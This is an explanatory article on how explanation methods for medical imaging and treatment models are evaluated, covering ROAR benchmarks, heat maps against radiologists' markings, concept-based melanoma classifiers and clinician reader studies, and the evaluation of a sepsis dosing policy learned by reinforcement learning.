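Deleting the pixels that a good heat map marks should make the network less accurate, but accuracy may fall only because the altered image is unlike the images the network was trained on. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in a standard collection of photographs with a constant colour, and accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.5%, so most of the useful information was still there.

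Hooker and colleagues' benchmark, ROAR (remove and retrain), therefore retrains the model after removing pixels. It ranks each image's pixels by the importance a method assigns them, replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% in every training and test image, and trains five new networks on the result. The more accuracy drops, the better the method scores. They tested plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation on three photograph collections, and none beat a random choice of pixels. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the maps of many noisy copies of an image, did much better.

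Other researchers got similar results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that accuracy fell only after the 70% of pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked highest had been removed. Grad-CAM did well in that paper and in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), which reports that Integrated Gradients performed poorly despite satisfying completeness. Completeness is a mathematical guarantee about the sum of the attributions, and it evidently doesn't ensure that the largest ones mark the most useful pixels.

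ROAR also has serious weaknesses. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels to help classify the image. For example, if a map marks the outline of a bird, removing those pixels leaves a gap in the shape of a bird.

Blurring is another way to get a good score. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of deleting pixels that use no information about any model. This table gives the accuracy of the retrained networks on photographs of birds:

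| Share of pixels removed | Scattered at random | One random rectangle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

The network can fill in scattered holes from neighbouring pixels, but not a large rectangle, so the rectangle would count as a far better explanation under ROAR. Song and colleagues then blurred the maps of real attribution methods. Blurring cannot add any information about the network, yet it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons. ROAD, a later variant meant to fix problems with ROAR, had the same bias, and blurring improved its score in 78 of 81. Grad-CAM's good results on CIFAR-10 may therefore be partly due to its blurry maps, a possibility raised in the 2021 study.

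Hooker and colleagues had already argued that if removing pixels lowers accuracy more than random deletion does, those pixels were very likely informative. The rectangles are consistent with this, because they remove information about the bird. But they show that a pixel can be informative about the label without being important to the network under test. It would be fairer to compare each map with random shapes that are equally blurry.

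Retraining creates a further problem when a network relies on shortcuts. Suppose a COVID-19 network relies entirely on side markers, and a faithful map marks only those. After their removal, a new network could learn to use the image borders instead and be just as accurate, so ROAR would give the faithful map a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant inputs are gone, so they test several levels of removal. An auditor studying one particular network would do better to edit the image and run that network again, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers.

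### Comparing heat maps with radiologists' markings

Medical researchers often judge a heat map by whether it highlights the disease. Saporta and colleagues compared seven methods this way in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), using ten kinds of finding, such as an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung. Radiologists outlined each finding, and the researchers measured how well the maps matched the outlines. Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven methods were significantly worse than a separate group of radiologists who marked the same images. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for small findings and those with complicated shapes.

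Intersection over union is a common measure of how well a heat map matches a radiologist's marking. It is the area that both cover divided by the area that at least one of them covers. If each covers 100 squares of a grid and they share 50, the result is 50/150 = 0.33. The heat map has no natural border, so the researcher must first choose how bright a pixel has to be to count as marked, and a different cut-off can change the result.

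A heat map that closely matches a radiologist's outline of the disease is plausible, but it may not be faithful, meaning that it may not show what the network used. If a network relies on side markers, a faithful map would highlight the letter "L" and score zero against the outline. A program that coloured the same part of the lungs in every image, without running the network, would score better.

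A poor match can therefore mean either that the map is wrong or that the network is relying on the wrong things, and DeGrave and colleagues point out that earlier critics of heat maps had not established which. They tested their own maps by replacing the 10% of pixels with the highest attributions in 100 images that the network had classified as free of COVID-19. This changed the output more than replacing random pixels did, which suggests that the maps were at least partly faithful. However, they did not retrain the network, so the unnatural look of the edited images may have contributed to the change.

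Sundararajan and colleagues add that an object's surroundings can be legitimate evidence. Their network used the leaf as well as the butterfly on it. In an X-ray, a network may use a breathing tube as a sign that the patient is seriously ill, although no radiologist would outline the tube as pneumonia.

Defenders of the comparison can reply that agreement with radiologists is the right measure for doctors who want a map to help them find the disease. The comparison can also test faithfulness if researchers know what the network relies on, for instance because they planted a mark that alone determines the label. The pictures with two objects worked this way. But a method that finds a planted mark may still miss subtler patterns in real X-rays.

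### Shortcuts without a location, and newer models

Even a perfectly faithful heat map could not reveal some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* examines differences in contrast and sharpness between the COVID-19 images and the others, which can arise from different X-ray machines or image processing and affect the whole picture. A map might highlight the ribs because sharpness is easiest to measure at their edges, and a doctor would wrongly conclude that the network had found something in the bones. The study instead trained separate networks to detect these differences and applied them to several public datasets.

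Many recent image models, including many medical foundation models, are vision transformers, which cut a picture into square patches and repeatedly combine information from them. Developers train medical foundation models on large collections of scans, often with the written reports, and then adapt them to particular tasks. Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional feature maps, so developers have to adapt it to the grid of patches or use another method. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* changes the network so that people can read off what each patch contributes. The changed network is closer to an inherently interpretable model, although a patch's contribution still doesn't show which pattern within the patch mattered.

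Larger models and datasets do not automatically remove shortcuts. Training the pneumonia network on two hospital systems gave it more varied images than training on one would have, but also made it possible for the network to use the difference between the systems as a shortcut. A shortcut in a foundation model might end up in every tool that developers build from it. Some foundation models can describe an image in words, which is less vague than a coloured patch, but a fluent description can be as unfaithful as a heat map.

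The newer research has therefore clarified what the tests measure more than it has settled which map is best. Evidence about how explanations affect users is also limited. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians had evaluated explanations. Heat maps and other attributions often improved clinicians' opinion of a system, but the effect on clinicians' decisions was less clear.

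### Should validation come before explanation?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in health care* (2021) that explanations of this kind cannot justify trusting a model's decision about an individual patient. A bright patch over the lung shows where the important pixels are, but the doctor has to guess whether the network responded to fluid, the edge of the heart or something irrelevant. People tend to assume the network responded to whatever they would have looked for themselves. Ghassemi and her colleagues instead recommend thorough validation on data from the hospitals that will use the model, ideally in clinical trials. Doctors already prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work.

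DeGrave and colleagues conclude almost the opposite from their study, that such models should have to be explained before they are used on patients. Their main argument is that external validation can miss shortcuts present in both the training data and the external data. A network that partly relies on the direction of the X-ray beam may pass at five hospitals and fail at a sixth that positions its patients differently.

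The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Ghassemi and colleagues accept that developers can use explanations to find faults, and mainly object to showing a doctor a heat map beside one patient's result. DeGrave and colleagues used maps from many patients to find suspicious features, then tested those features by editing images. They also validated the networks first, and the drop in AUC at other hospitals showed how unreliable the networks were. Joseph Janizek, one of the three researchers, told the Allen School that a model may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that the problems only become clear over many images. A doctor who sees one map at a time would have difficulty noticing them.

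The comparison with drugs supports validation but also shows why validation alone may not be enough. A drug that works in a trial will usually work in much the same way at the next hospital, but an X-ray network may stop working when a hospital buys a new machine or changes the lettering on its side markers. Staff who don't know which features the network uses cannot tell which changes require a new test.

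## Melanoma diagnosis: medical concepts as explanations, and their effect on doctors

A heat map shows a doctor which part of an image influenced a network's output, but the doctor has to guess which feature in that part mattered. One classifier for skin lesions is meant to remove this guesswork by explaining its output in terms that dermatologists already use. It distinguishes melanoma, which causes most skin cancer deaths, from nevi, or ordinary moles. The two can look alike at an early stage, so dermatologists examine suspicious spots under magnification for signs such as grey patterns or thick branched lines.

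### Training a network on dermatologists' reasons

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) started with 3,611 magnified photographs of 1,981 lesions, all with a diagnosis confirmed by biopsy. They listed ten signs of melanoma and eight of a nevus. Fourteen dermatologists then chose the signs that explained each diagnosis and outlined where they saw them. The dermatologists knew the diagnosis beforehand, so they may have marked some signs they would otherwise have missed or dismissed.

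The network learned to predict the signs. During training, the program minimised this sum:

(error in predicting the signs) + 10 × (1 − overlap)

The overlap measures how closely the network's Grad-CAM heat map for a sign matches the area the dermatologists outlined. It is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, so a perfect match gives 1. The second term therefore pushes the network to detect each sign from the area the dermatologists outlined.

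The classifier diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two melanoma signs. The doctor sees the diagnosis, the signs in words, a note on whether the evidence for them is strong or weak, and a white outline around the relevant part of the lesion. The dermatologists who advised on the design had rejected coloured heat maps because the colours hid the lesion.

The network's heat maps were on average 35.9 times as strong inside the lesion as outside it, compared with 4.1 times for an ordinary network. Chanda and colleagues conclude that their classifier learned fewer false associations, for instance with rulers or pen marks on the skin. The higher ratio is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because training directly rewarded heat maps that fell inside the lesion.

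The signs chosen by the classifier overlapped with a doctor's about as much as two doctors' signs overlapped with each other. On a scale from 0 to 1, the averages were 0.27 and 0.28. Dermatologists evidently often give different reasons when they look at the same lesion. One annotator also affected the result by labelling most nevi "melanoma simulator". The classifier therefore often gave that as its reason, and many doctors disagreed with it.

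### Testing with concept activation vectors

The melanoma classifier belongs to a family of concept-based methods, which explain a model in terms of ideas that people use, such as "grey patterns", instead of pixels. Some of these methods work on networks that nobody trained to recognise the concepts. The best known is testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. To find out whether grey patterns matter to an ordinary melanoma network, a researcher would do the following:

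1. Collect photographs that show grey patterns and a random set of other photographs.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer, which are the numbers its units produce for each photograph.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction that leads most directly from the random photographs to those with grey patterns is the concept activation vector, v.
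4. For each photograph of a melanoma, calculate the gradient of the melanoma score with respect to the activations, and multiply it by v:

   S = gradient · v

If S is positive, moving the activations slightly towards "grey patterns" would raise the melanoma score.
5. Calculate the TCAV score, which is the share of melanoma photographs for which S is positive.

With only two units, v might be (0.6, 0.8). A photograph with a gradient of (2, −1) has S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so it counts towards the score. One with a gradient of (1, −2) has S = 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, so it does not. If S is positive for 80 of 100 melanomas, the TCAV score is 0.8.

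Any two sets of photographs produce a direction, even if the sets have nothing to do with a concept. The researcher therefore repeats the procedure with many random sets and accepts the result only if the scores for grey patterns differ clearly from the scores for random directions.

The TCAV score is a global explanation. It can help a developer check whether a network responds to rulers, but it doesn't show a doctor why one patient's lesion received a high score. It also measures how often a concept raises the network's output score, not by how much. The direction v depends on the example photographs used to compute it. If most of the photographs with grey patterns also contain a ruler, v will partly represent rulers, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the network has learned a medical concept.

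### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model, a design that Koh and colleagues described in 2020, builds the concepts into the network. It has two parts:

concepts = g(image)

diagnosis = f(concepts)

The first part, g, predicts the concepts from the image. The second part, f, uses only these predictions to make a diagnosis. Developers can train the two parts separately, or together by minimising the diagnosis error plus λ times the concept error, where λ sets how much the concepts matter.

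In the 2024 melanoma classifier, f is the rule that at least two melanoma signs mean melanoma, so the last step is inherently interpretable and a doctor can correct it. For example, if the classifier detects exactly two signs and the doctor sees that one is really a reflection, removing it changes the diagnosis to nevus. However, the signs are detected by a neural network, and the doctor can't see why it detected a given sign.

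The design can reduce accuracy, because two lesions with the same signs must receive the same diagnosis even if other details distinguish them. When Koh and colleagues classified photographs of 200 bird species, an ordinary network was right about 82% of the time, a bottleneck trained together with its final step about 80%, and one trained in separate steps about 76%. On knee X-rays, the bottleneck performed about as well as the ordinary network. The result depends on whether the list of concepts captures the information required for the task.

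The 2024 classifier had a balanced accuracy of 81%, against 80% for an ordinary network of the same type. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of melanomas and nevi classified correctly. Chanda and colleagues say this result refutes the idea that interpretability reduces performance. But with about 200 test images, each figure is uncertain by more than five percentage points in either direction, so the comparison could have missed a modest loss of accuracy.

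A more serious problem is leakage, in which concept values carry hidden information. A bottleneck usually passes on a number for each concept, such as 0.9 for "grey patterns", rather than a yes or no. Suppose the network learns to output 0.9 when the photograph contains a ruler and 0.8 when it doesn't. A doctor would read both as "grey patterns present". But if f adds 20 × (value − 0.85) to the melanoma score, the ruler's presence raises the score by 1 and its absence lowers the score by 1. The diagnosis then depends on the ruler, although the explanation lists only grey patterns. Training both parts together encourages this, because anything that improves the diagnosis lowers the total error.

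The rule of two signs closes this channel by passing on only yes or no. A ruler in the image can still cause the network to report grey patterns.

The next version of the melanoma classifier does not have the strict bottleneck. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) explain that the first version could learn only from annotated photographs, which limited how well it worked on new ones. They added a separate output that predicts the diagnosis directly, and trained it on photographs with and without annotations. The new version's balanced accuracy was 86.5% on test images from the same sources as the training data and 76.9% on images from another clinic, compared with 83.6% and 77.1% for an ordinary network.

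This change weakens the link between the explanation and the diagnosis. Both outputs use the same network, so they will often agree, but the diagnosis no longer follows from the listed signs. If the doctor removed a sign they considered wrong, the diagnosis would not change. The signs may describe the lesion correctly without being the reasons for the diagnosis.

### Two studies with dermatologists

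Researchers tested each version in a reader study, in which doctors diagnose stored images. In 2024, 116 clinicians, almost all of them dermatologists, diagnosed the same 15 images three times, at least two weeks apart. They had no help the first time, the classifier's diagnosis the second time, and both its diagnosis and explanation the third time. In 2025, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images twice, first with the classifier's diagnosis and then with its explanation added, while a webcam or an eye tracker recorded their eye movements.

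| | 2024 study | 2025 study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced accuracy without AI | 66.2% | not tested |
| With AI advice | 72.3% | 79.9% |
| With AI advice and explanations | 73.2% | 82.7% |
| P value for adding explanations | 0.34 | 0.013 |
| Doctors who did better / worse / the same with explanations | 52 / 34 / 30 | 34 / 20 / 22 |

The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if explanations had no effect. In the 2024 study, the classifier's advice clearly helped, but the further gain from explanations could easily have been chance. Explanations did raise the doctors' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the classifier by 18%. In the 2025 study, accuracy also rose, by 2.8 percentage points, although 20 of the 76 dermatologists became less accurate.

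Chanda and colleagues suggest three reasons for the better result in 2025. The dermatologists only had to make a diagnosis, whereas in 2024 they also had to rate their trust and confidence. The classifier was more accurate. It also presented only its most confident explanation, while the earlier one could present several, including doubtful ones. All three reasons are plausible, but because the studies differed in all three ways at once, they can't show which change mattered, if any did.

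The difference between the two studies' results may be due to chance. A rough calculation from the P values puts the effect of explanations between −1 and +3 points in the first study and between +0.5 and +5 points in the second, so an effect of one or two points would fit both. If the true effect were the same in both studies, a gap as large as the observed one would occur by chance about one time in five.

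A practice effect could also account for some of the gain. All participants saw the explanations last, on images they had already diagnosed with the AI's advice. Chanda and colleagues cite research showing that doctors remember medical images poorly, which makes it less likely that participants recalled particular lesions. But they could still have become better at the task or looked more carefully the second time. When participants in the 2025 study agreed with the classifier, their eyes stopped at more points per image with explanations than without (16.7 against 14.2). Some of those stops were presumably on the explanation itself. A control group that did the second round without explanations would have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the explanations.

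The two studies also had different results on who benefits from explanations. In the 2024 study, doctors with more experience of examining magnified lesions gained slightly more, and those who rarely examined them became less accurate. In the 2025 study, years in dermatology made no difference. In both studies, about half of the lesions were melanomas, a far higher share than a dermatologist normally sees.

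### Over-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting a model's advice when it is wrong. Explanations can increase it by making all advice more convincing, and whether this raises or lowers accuracy depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a diagnosis has two possible answers, and explanations raise the doctors' acceptance of right and wrong advice alike by 5 percentage points:

| Share of advice that is right | Change in the doctors' accuracy |
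| --- | --- |
| 100% | +5.0 points |
| 81% | +3.1 points |
| 57% | +0.7 points |
| 30% | −2.0 points |

In the second row, doctors gain 0.81 × 5 = 4.05 points from the right advice and lose 0.19 × 5 = 0.95 from the wrong advice. The explanations in this example contain no useful information, yet a trial with an accurate model would show that they help.

The top row resembles the experiment in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, which reports a benefit from explanations. The researchers showed participants only correct advice, and they acknowledge that wrong advice could have impaired performance. The result therefore can't show whether the explanations helped participants judge the advice or just persuaded them to accept it.

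The 2024 melanoma study did count both kinds. With explanations, the doctors agreed with the classifier in 79.5% of cases, up from 77.1% without them. When the classifier was wrong, their agreement rose from 63% to 67.9%, though this increase could be due to chance. If about 19 of every 100 diagnoses were wrong, as the classifier's accuracy implies, explanations led to roughly 0.9 more agreements with wrong advice and 1.5 more with right advice per 100 diagnoses. The net gain is 0.6 points, close to the 0.9 the study measured. So the explanations seem to have made the doctors more willing to agree without making them much better at noticing errors.

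### A model with a deliberate bias

*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues, 2023) reports the clearest test of whether explanations protect doctors from a bad model. In this randomised experiment, doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. They judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw explanations with the AI's predictions and 231 did not.

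Every participant saw three patients with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a biased one. One biased model always reported a high likelihood of heart failure if the patient's body mass index was 30 or more, according to the trial registration reproduced in BiotechHunter's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*. The explanations were Grad-CAM heat maps over the X-ray and appeared whenever the model scored a diagnosis above 50 out of 100.

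Without AI, the participants were right 73% of the time. Healthcare Dive reports that the standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 points without explanations and 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Explanations recovered only 2.3 of those points, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

The bias was visible in these explanations. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that they explicitly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in a model biased about patients over 80. A clinician who saw the highlighted bone still had to realise that it had nothing to do with pneumonia or heart failure, and that the prediction was therefore unreliable. As with the shortcuts in the COVID-19 networks, this is hard to notice from a single patient's heat map.

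A written list of medical signs might have been easier to judge than a heat map, since "low bone density" is plainly not a sign of pneumonia. The experiment didn't test this, and a list might not help if a biased model had learned to give medically plausible reasons.

### Brain tumours and broken bones

Other experiments with heat maps had similar results. Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade gliomas, a type of brain tumour, on 25 MRI scans each. The neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The last increase was not statistically significant.

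Jin and Fatehi compared 16 explanation methods by computer and chose SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image, because it represented the model most faithfully. Unfaithfulness therefore doesn't obviously explain the small gain. The model was right 88.0% of the time, and the neurosurgeons nearly matched that with the prediction alone. They could have done better than the model only by recognising its mistakes, and the heat maps gave them little help with that. According to the review by Ud Din and colleagues, 31% of the changes the neurosurgeons made because of the explanation were for the worse.

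Explanations have more opportunity to help when a model is often wrong. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) used a model that had performed well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of 21 examinations of arms and hands from a hospital. 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers judged each image first by itself, then with a heat map, and finally with the AI's diagnosis and stated confidence.

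The heat map barely changed overall accuracy, from 52.2% to 52.8%, and significantly lowered it for patients who had an injury or disease. The AI's diagnosis raised overall accuracy to 60.6%, but where it was wrong, participants were 4.8 points less accurate than without AI. Students lost 9.6 points in those cases and changed their minds more often than qualified radiographers. Many participants used a phone or a home computer, which probably made their accuracy unusually low, so the effects may differ in size in a hospital.

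### The wider evidence

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies of this kind and rated 31 as having a high risk of bias, 13 a moderate risk and 8 a low risk (these add up to 52, so the review either counted one study twice or made some other error). They automatically rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk. This rule is strict, but it reflects a real weakness, since about two thirds of the studies had ten clinicians or fewer.

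Of the 34 studies that directly measured diagnostic decisions, the review counts 23 as positive. That count overstates the benefit of explanations, because some of these studies compared AI with explanations to no AI. For example, the review cites the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as a positive result, although 5.2 of those 6 percentage points came from the prediction alone.

The more rigorous studies were less encouraging. In one with 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer, more detailed explanations lowered accuracy. In another, 45 emergency doctors used an AI with Grad-CAM heat maps on real patients during the COVID-19 pandemic, and it did not change their diagnoses. Only six of the 51 studies directly tested whether explanations affect over-reliance. Two found that explanations reduced it, two found that they increased it, one found no effect, and one had mixed results. In one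 of the two studies that found an increase, clinicians followed the AI in 86% of the cases where researchers had deliberately made it give a wrong answer.

Concept-based explanations look more promising in the review, but the evidence for them is thin. Radiologists in one study rated heat maps of prostate scans poorly, while seven radiologists in another liked concept-based explanations and scored the scans more accurately with them. The largest study's finding is about opinions. Its 46 clinicians at six hospitals considered concept-based explanations of pregnancy ultrasound useful about three quarters of the time. In a study with six clinicians, explanations based on concepts and typical examples raised confidence in wrong predictions as well as right ones.

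### Why ratings of trust are weak evidence

Many of these studies ask clinicians what they think of a system. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) collects such questions, including "Did the tool improve your accuracy in grading splenic injuries?" A doctor can't know the answer without learning which of their diagnoses were correct, both with and without the tool.

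Doctors' trust in a classifier is useful only if it is higher when the classifier is right. In the 2024 melanoma study, doctors rated their trust at 7.55 out of 10 when they agreed with the classifier and 4.8 when they disagreed, so the rating largely reflected whether the classifier had confirmed their opinion. Average trust was almost the same when the classifier was confident (6.95) as when it was not (6.96), even though doctors could see on the display whether it was confident.

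Trust and accuracy can also move in opposite directions. Among Rainey and colleagues' participants, trust fell by 0.7 points on a five-point scale during the experiment, even though the AI's diagnoses made them more accurate on average. The fall was reasonable, since the AI was wrong nearly half the time. Doctors' ratings of their own understanding can also be unreliable. The review describes a study of 27 ophthalmologists who often thought they understood an AI's output better than they did.

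Ratings are still useful, because doctors will ignore a tool they find confusing, and the dermatologists' complaint about coloured heat maps led to a better display. But an explanation that makes doctors trust a model more helps patients only if the doctors also make fewer mistakes, including when the model is wrong. Some researchers now design explanations with that goal. In one small experiment that Ud Din and colleagues describe, ten clinicians saw arguments for and against a diagnosis. Their accuracy improved, and their trust better matched whether the AI was right.

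## Sepsis treatment: explaining drug doses chosen by reinforcement learning

Sepsis is a severe infection that causes life-threatening organ failure. Intensive-care doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Too much or too little of either can kill, and doctors differ widely in the doses they choose. No test can confirm that a dose was right, so researchers can't count how often doctors are right with and without explanations, as they can for melanoma, which a biopsy can confirm.

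*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known attempt to learn doses for sepsis treatment from data. The system, called the AI Clinician, was built with reinforcement learning and recommends a dose of fluid and a dose of vasopressor every four hours.

### How the AI Clinician learned its doses

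Reinforcement learning usually works by trial and error, which would be far too dangerous with patients. Komorowski and colleagues used old records instead, from 17,083 admissions to intensive care at a teaching hospital in Boston. They proceeded as follows:

1. Cut each record into four-hour blocks, covering up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis. Each block contains 48 variables, such as age, vital signs and laboratory results.
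2. Sort the blocks into 750 clusters of similar measurements. Each cluster is a state, and the program treats all patients in it alike.
3. Divide the doses of each treatment into five levels, one of which is no treatment. The 25 combinations are the actions.
4. Give a reward of +100 at the end of the record if the patient was alive 90 days after admission, and −100 if not. There are no other rewards.
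5. Count how often each action in each state led to each next state, leaving out transitions that occurred fewer than five times.
6. Calculate the value of every action in every state, and recommend the action with the highest value.

The action value Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and choosing the best available actions from then on:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [ R(s′) + γ × max Q(s′, a′) ]

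The sum runs over the possible next states s′. T is the probability of reaching s′, R is the reward for reaching it, and the last term is the value of the best action a′ there. The discount factor γ is 0.99, so late deaths count almost as much as early ones.

Suppose a low vasopressor dose leads to a stable state worth 80 points in 60% of cases and to a worse state worth 20 points in the other 40%. The low dose's value is 0.99 × (0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20) = 55.4. If a higher dose leads to the stable state in 70% of cases, its value is 61.4, so the program recommends the higher dose. Each patient who survives instead of dying adds 200 points, so the 6-point gap means roughly three more survivors per 100 patients.

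On average, the AI Clinician recommends less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors give. Komorowski and colleagues tested it on a second dataset, with 79,073 admissions to 128 American hospitals. Doctors gave those patients vasopressors 17% of the time, and the AI Clinician would have recommended them 30% of the time.

The finished policy is a table with 750 rows, and anyone with it can look up the recommended dose for each state. But a doctor can't readily interpret the states, because each is a cluster based on 48 measurements and has no medical name. The clusters can also be unstable. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) trained a similar sepsis policy with 100 clusters, then repeated the clustering four times from different random starting points. The new policies recommended the same treatment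 as the original in only 26% of cases.

A state also includes only the patient history that its measurements record. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, point out that the AI Clinician could therefore recommend sudden changes in vasopressor dose, contrary to usual practice. The system might also recommend more fluid for a patient who visibly has too much, because hospitals cannot record every loss of fluid electronically.

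### What a doctor would need to know about a dose

Reinforcement learning chooses a drug dose partly because of the states the patient may reach later, much as a car brakes because of a bend ahead. An explanation of the dose therefore has to include those possible future states as well as the patient's current condition, whereas an explanation of a melanoma diagnosis only has to show what the network detected in the image.

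The recommended dose also depends on the reward. The AI Clinician's reward covers only survival, so a treatment that saved slightly more lives but left many survivors with damaged kidneys would get a higher value than one that avoided the damage. A doctor who would weigh both outcomes needs to know that the dose was chosen for survival alone.

The values of the other doses also matter. If the recommended dose has a value of 61.4, a doctor whose own choice has a value of 55.4 may want to reconsider, but one whose choice has a value of 61.3 has little reason to change it.

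Even a complete and faithful explanation can only show why a dose has the highest estimated value, and that estimate may be wrong. The estimate is hard to check because a patient may survive despite a poor decision or die despite the best one. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) calls the effect of treatment on individual sepsis patients "largely unknowable".

### Judging a policy from old records

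To estimate how well an untried policy would work, researchers give more weight to patients whose doctors happened to act as the policy would have. This is called importance sampling. Each patient gets the weight

w = Π [ π_AI(a | s) / π_doctors(a | s) ]

The product runs over all of the patient's four-hour blocks. The numerator is the probability that the new policy would choose the dose the patient received, and the denominator is how often doctors chose it in that state. Weighted importance sampling then takes a weighted average of the patients' total rewards R:

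V = Σ wR / Σ w

If the policy always chooses its recommended dose, a patient who receives a different dose even once gets a weight of zero. Komorowski and colleagues therefore assumed that the policy follows its own recommendation 99% of the time and picks other doses 1% of the time. If doctors give the recommended dose half the time, each block in which a patient receives it multiplies the patient's weight by 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If the patient instead receives a dose that doctors give a quarter of the time, and the 1% is divided equally among the other 24 doses, the block multiplies the weight by (0.01/24)/0.25 ≈ 0.0017. A single disagreement therefore makes the patient's weight more than 1,000 times smaller than it would have been with the recommended dose.

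On the second dataset, the AI Clinician's policy had an estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. The AI Clinician's estimate looks too high. Ignoring the discount, 84.5 corresponds to a death rate of about 8%, half the 16.4% of patients who died in hospital, and including the discount would lower the implied rate further. Komorowski and colleagues themselves note that attempts to reduce sepsis deaths with new treatments had failed for 10 to 15 years.

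Gottesman and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's developers, showed how such estimates go wrong. When they tested a similar policy of their own on 3,855 patients, an average of only 25 had a weight above zero. These patients were also unusual, having stayed in intensive care for an average of 3.7 blocks, compared with 13 for the whole group. The AI Clinician's 1% allowance gives every patient some weight, but most of the total weight still goes to patients whose doctors agreed with the policy throughout.

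With one version of the method, never treating anyone appeared to be the best policy. The only patients whose care matched this policy had received neither drug, and they were less ill to begin with. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) describes a similar failure, in which a policy that withheld treatment only from critically ill patients would score well. Doctors almost never do this, so the patients most likely to die would have weights near zero.

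Komorowski and colleagues also reported that patients whose doses were closest to the AI Clinician's recommendations had the lowest death rate. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for their own policy, for random doses and for no treatment. Sicker patients get higher doses and die more often, and most of the dose levels are close to zero compared with the highest doses. Under almost any policy, therefore, patients seem to do best when their actual doses are close to the recommended ones.

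Because the statistics are so weak, Gottesman and colleagues recommend that clinicians inspect the policy, including which inputs it uses and where it departs from normal practice. The policies they trained tended to recommend very little treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the program selected treatments doctors had rarely tried. An intensive-care doctor would spot this mistake in a simple summary of doses by severity of illness. The AI Clinician's developers reduced this risk by excluding rarely used actions.

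### An explanation that leaves out the dose

The AI Clinician's developers later tested whether explanations influence doctors. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses of fluid and vasopressor for patients described on a computer. The explanation was a list of five inputs, similar to what a doctor might expect from a feature attribution. The program had ranked the patient's inputs by how close each was to the average for the patient's state, on the reasoning that a recommendation applies best to a typical patient in that state.

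This list explains why the patient belongs to a state, but not why the recommended dose is best in that state. Suppose a patient's temperature and sodium are typical of the state but their blood pressure is unusually low. The list would rank temperature and sodium above blood pressure, which most doctors would consider first when choosing a vasopressor dose. The list also doesn't depend on the action values, so replacing them with random numbers would change the recommended doses but not the explanation. It would therefore fail the kind of randomisation test that Adebayo and colleagues applied to heat maps.

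Each doctor completed four practice cases and then twelve more under four conditions. In one condition, they saw only the patient's data. In the other three, they also saw the doses that doctors had given to patients in the same state, the AI Clinician's dose, or that dose with the explanation. The table compares their doses with those chosen for the same patients from the data alone.

| Added information | Average difference in fluid (ml per hour) | Average difference in vasopressor (µg per kg per minute) |
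| --- | --- | --- |
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI dose | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI dose with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

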